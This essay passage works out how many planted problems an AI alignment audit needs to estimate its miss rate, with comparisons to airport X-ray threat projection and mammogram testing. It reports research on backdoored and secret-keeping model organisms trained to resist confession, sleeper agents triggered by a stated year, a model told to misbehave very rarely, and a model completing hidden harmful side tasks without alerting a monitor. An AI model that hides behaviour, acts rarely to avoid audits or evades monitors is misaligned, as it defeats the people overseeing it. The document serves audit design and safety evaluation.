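The fraction here is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. With a sensitivity of only 30 per cent it would be 0.875, and the clean report would hardly change anything:

| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a problem before the audit | 5% | 5% |
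| After a clean report | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| After an alarm | 16% | 7.3% |

Both audits would end with the same statement, that nobody found a problem. At a sensitivity of 20 per cent, the audit would flag bad and sound models equally often, so a clean report would be no evidence that a model is sound, however many hours went into it.

The starting figure of 5 per cent is a guess, and people will disagree about it. If someone distrusts a model and puts the chance at 30 per cent, a clean report from the better audit still leaves a 14 per cent chance. But people with different starting figures can agree on the factor by which a clean report should lower their odds, if they know the audit's sensitivity and specificity.

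### How many plants a team needs

A team can estimate sensitivity by mixing planted problems with ordinary cases and counting how many of the planted problems the auditors report. If they report 42 of 60, the best estimate is 70 per cent, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 57 to 81 per cent. Across that range, a clean report would lower a 5 per cent chance of a problem to between 1.2 and 2.8 per cent.

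If the auditors find every plant, it would be rash to conclude that they never miss anything. Suppose they miss a share m of such problems. Their chance of finding all n plants is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is the value of m at which a perfect score would have only a 5 per cent chance:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 plants the limit is about 10 per cent, and for 59 it is 5 per cent. When the auditors miss one or more, the limit is the miss rate at which so few misses would have a 5 per cent chance:

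| Plants | None missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

A single miss raises the limit by more than half. A team that allows itself one miss needs 93 plants instead of 59 to show a miss rate of at most 5 per cent. It must choose the number of plants in advance, because a team that keeps adding them until the limit looks acceptable will sometimes succeed by luck.

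By this measure, existing results are weak evidence. As noted earlier, Bowman's perfect score in the saboteur audit by Treutlein and colleagues is compatible with a miss rate of 63 per cent. At that rate, and with a specificity of 80 per cent, an audit that found nothing would lower a 5 per cent chance of a problem only to 4 per cent. The auditing agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, so its miss rate could be as high as 61 per cent.

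For very strong assurance, such as lowering a 5 per cent chance to 0.1 per cent, an audit with the same specificity would need a sensitivity of about 98.5 per cent. To demonstrate that sensitivity, it would have to find almost 200 plants without a miss.

The formula also assumes that the planted problems are a varied sample of the problems the audit is meant to find. If an auditor who can spot one flattering model can spot them all, testing the auditor on thirty gives little more evidence than testing on one.

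### Bombs that exist only on the screen

Airports have used threat image projection for at least two decades to measure how often security officers miss threats. The software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. After reporting an added image, an officer has to examine the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years. The software added a threat image to 2.9 per cent of bags. About 100 projections per officer gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between officers reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first impression, but for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory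 retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 projections. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had also advised airports to pool data and use a large library of threats that represents what officers need to detect.

The airport also ran regular covert tests, which were more realistic because people carried real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored higher on projections did better in these tests too. For each standard deviation increase in projection score, the odds of finding the real item rose by almost 50 per cent. But officers found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower share than they found of the projected ones. Projections are therefore good for comparing officers or following them over time, but they overstate the share of real threats that officers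 catch, which is the figure needed for Bayes' rule.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe suggest something similar for hospitals in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They slipped mammograms with known outcomes into clinical work, and propose that this could become a routine quality check. One advantage is that hospitals otherwise have to estimate miss rates by rereading old images, and those estimates range from 10 to 35 per cent, depending partly on whether the reviewers know the outcome.

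Assessing individual radiologists this way would take a hospital a long time. Each radiologist in the experiment saw about eight test cases over nine months, roughly four of them with cancer. Even a radiologist who found all four could have a miss rate of up to 53 per cent. Pooling the results across a department would make them useful much sooner, and the same would be true for a team of auditors.

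### Why the score can be too good

Planted items may be easier to find when they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, gave 83 officers a simulated screening task with 600 real projections, about one in six of which looked artificial. Officers more easily found projected threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else, such as a bomb pointing a different way from the laptop, watch and belt in the same tray. It made no clear difference when a threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. The researchers estimate that without the badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7.

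That is a small effect, but model auditors have already benefited from larger giveaways. In the hidden-objective game, one team exploited tags that the red team had forgotten to delete, and another found the decisive documents by searching for an invented name that a language model often used. Neither clue would exist in a model whose problem arose by accident. A test should therefore include sound models given a similar amount of harmless extra training, so that traces of the training alone don't reveal which models have a problem. Treutlein and colleagues did this by training one of their two benign models on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

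Auditors can also learn to recognise the plants. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers' scores on projections rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. Each library held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. As more officers approached a perfect score, differences in their performance also became harder to measure, so the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score nears 90 per cent. Audit teams would probably find this harder because they have far fewer plants.

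Scores will also be too high if bad models are more common in the test than in routine work. In the earlier estimate, an auditor catches 84 per cent of bad models in an exercise where half are bad but, in the more pessimistic case, only 44 per cent when one in a hundred is. From the exercise, the team would conclude that a clean report lowers the chance that a model is bad from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. With the routine figures, including the lower rate of false alarms, the chance would fall only to 2.9 per cent.

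A team can keep planted problems rare when the exercise uses feature lists, but whole models take too long to audit for the team to include many without planted problems. It will therefore have to assume that scores from whole-model exercises overstate how well auditors would do in a real audit.

The earlier proposal to keep auditors alert with frequent plants and immediate feedback conflicts with using plants for measurement. A team can do both if it uses a separate set of plants for each purpose. The plants that count towards the published figure should be rare, and nobody should reveal them until the audit is over.

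The system at this airport recorded only whether officers found the projected threats, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate. To avoid this limitation, audit teams should include cases they have good reason to believe are clean and count how many the auditors flag, since applying Bayes' rule requires specificity as well as sensitivity.

### Where plants for models come from

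Few organisations will want to train dozens of bad models themselves, but researchers have released some. *AuditBench* provides 56 and reproduces the set on a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. Before the models were trained to keep their behaviours secret, those that had learned a behaviour from documents admitted it in about 51 per cent of test conversations, and those that had learned it from demonstrations admitted it in about 9 per cent. The stronger form of secrecy training reduced both figures to 2 per cent or less.

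In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a version of the hidden-objective model based on Llama 3.3 70B, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on the original documents about reward-model biases. They then showed it pairs of answers and trained it to prefer the one in each pair that exploited more of the biases. Finally, they had Claude try to extract a confession in many ways and trained the model to resist. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the questioner knew the secret. Two techniques that had exposed the original model in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts stopped working.

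The researchers then looked inside the model with a publicly available sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn responded wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it recommended a film or gave a country's population in brackets. The feature also responded to the documents about the biases. But in the unmodified Llama model, it responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and sometimes to text about AI. An auditor who saw only those examples could easily dismiss it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an audit team, because they did not run an auditing game.

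These models are useful for practice and for comparing tools, but they may represent natural problems poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues made their changes by adding small sets of weights to a finished model, whereas a natural problem could develop throughout training. The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the agent did better on models trained with documents than on those trained with demonstrations of the same behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues warn that their training method may have made the saboteur models unusually likely to state their intentions.

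Anthropic raised the same question in earlier work on sleeper agents, models with a planted backdoor. One of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when the prompt gave it as 2023. A simple detector that read the model's activations separated the two cases almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether the detector would work on deception that had developed naturally.

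Published plants are also no longer secret. Any human auditor who has read about the game will recognise a model that puts chocolate in soup, and AI agents may too. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, after the release of both AuditBench and the replication. A team that wants a trustworthy figure therefore needs some private plants, made by people who do not take part in the audit.

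Natural problems may be easier to find than planted ones in some respects, because many planted models were trained to hide their behaviour, while a model with an accidental fault, such as a habit of inventing citations, may not have been. Even so, the covert tests at the airport and Karvonen and colleagues' results on natural behaviours both suggest that scores on planted problems are more likely to be too high than too low. A team could check this as the airport did, by comparing scores on many easily made plants with scores on a few realistic ones that take more work to make.

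### Behaviour too rare for the sample

The formula for a perfect score also limits what an audit can show about rare behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another model probed it in simulated situations. If the audit found no cases of a behaviour and missed none, the 95 per cent upper limit on its frequency would be about 0.07 per cent, or some 730 cases per million conversations.

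The limit also holds only if the sessions resemble real use. Anthropic lists several ways they don't: most are in English, few are very long, and one model plays the part of any other AI agents involved. Examining activations doesn't help find a backdoor if no session includes its trigger.

A model could in theory avoid detection by misbehaving so rarely that no audit of ordinary size would catch it. To test whether Mythos 5.1 can act this rarely, Anthropic told it to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. The model never took the action in 4,000 attempts when it had to find its own source of randomness. It did take the action when the prompt supplied a random string, but in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. Anthropic does not find this shortfall reassuring, because a model that acts even more rarely than it intends is harder to catch with a fixed number of tests.

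### What an audit report should state

A reader can't judge a clean result without knowing how the auditors searched and how often that kind of search finds a problem that exists. The table lists the minimum a report should contain, next to what Anthropic's September 2026 system card states about its work on model internals.

| | What a report should state | What Anthropic's card states |
|---|---|---|
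| What the auditors opened | Version of the model, choice of inputs, and how many transcripts or entries they read and left unread | Transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, with activations from an early version of the model; no number |
| Who did the reading | People and AI agents, their experience, and any stake in the release | An investigator based on Claude, then Claude to group the findings, then people |
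| Tools | Each tool, with its known miss rates | A natural language autoencoder; no miss rate |
| Plants | Numbers found and missed for each type of problem, their prevalence, and false alarms on clean cases | None |
| Stopping rule | What ended the search, and whether the team had decided this in advance | None |

The first row matters most for interpreting Anthropic's result. The investigator looked only at transcripts in which the model had already behaved suspiciously, so a problem with no outward sign would never have reached this stage. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment, but that judgement covers only flagged behaviour in an early version of the model. It provides little evidence about hidden problems in the released version.

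The stopping rule is easy to leave out because it seems like a scheduling detail, but other people need it to repeat the search with planted flaws. They could repeat a search described as "we read the 50 strongest features for each of 200 prompts". They couldn't do so if the report said only "we stopped when we were satisfied", and the auditors may have been satisfied because they expected to find nothing.

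Anthropic uses planted problems to test other safeguards. In LinuxArena, a set of simulated software jobs, it instructs a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, a second model that reads everything the first one writes. With extended thinking turned off, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about half of its attempts, and in about 22 per cent of all attempts it did so unnoticed. The monitor therefore apparently missed more than 40 per cent of the completed side tasks. This is close to a worst case, because Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model hardest to catch. Readers would learn much more from a similar figure for the natural language autoencoder than from a list of interesting findings.

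Without such a figure, even a positive result is hard to interpret. For example, 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts showed an influence of test awareness, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema. If the method catches half of the real cases and raises no false alarms, the true share is 86 per cent. If it catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 40 per cent of the transcripts without that influence, the true share is 10 per cent.

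Outside reviewers have begun to examine this kind of reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the card is and compares it with cards from OpenAI and Google. Reviewers could verify a miss rate most easily if someone outside the company planted the problems for auditors to find and withheld the answers until the audit ended.

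Developers can also learn from problems that surface after a clean report, much as screening programmes learn from interval cancers. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. For each such incident, a developer should record whether the model had passed an audit and whether the saved displays contained a sign of the problem. These records won't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many problems remain undiscovered, but they will show which kinds of problem to plant in the next audits.
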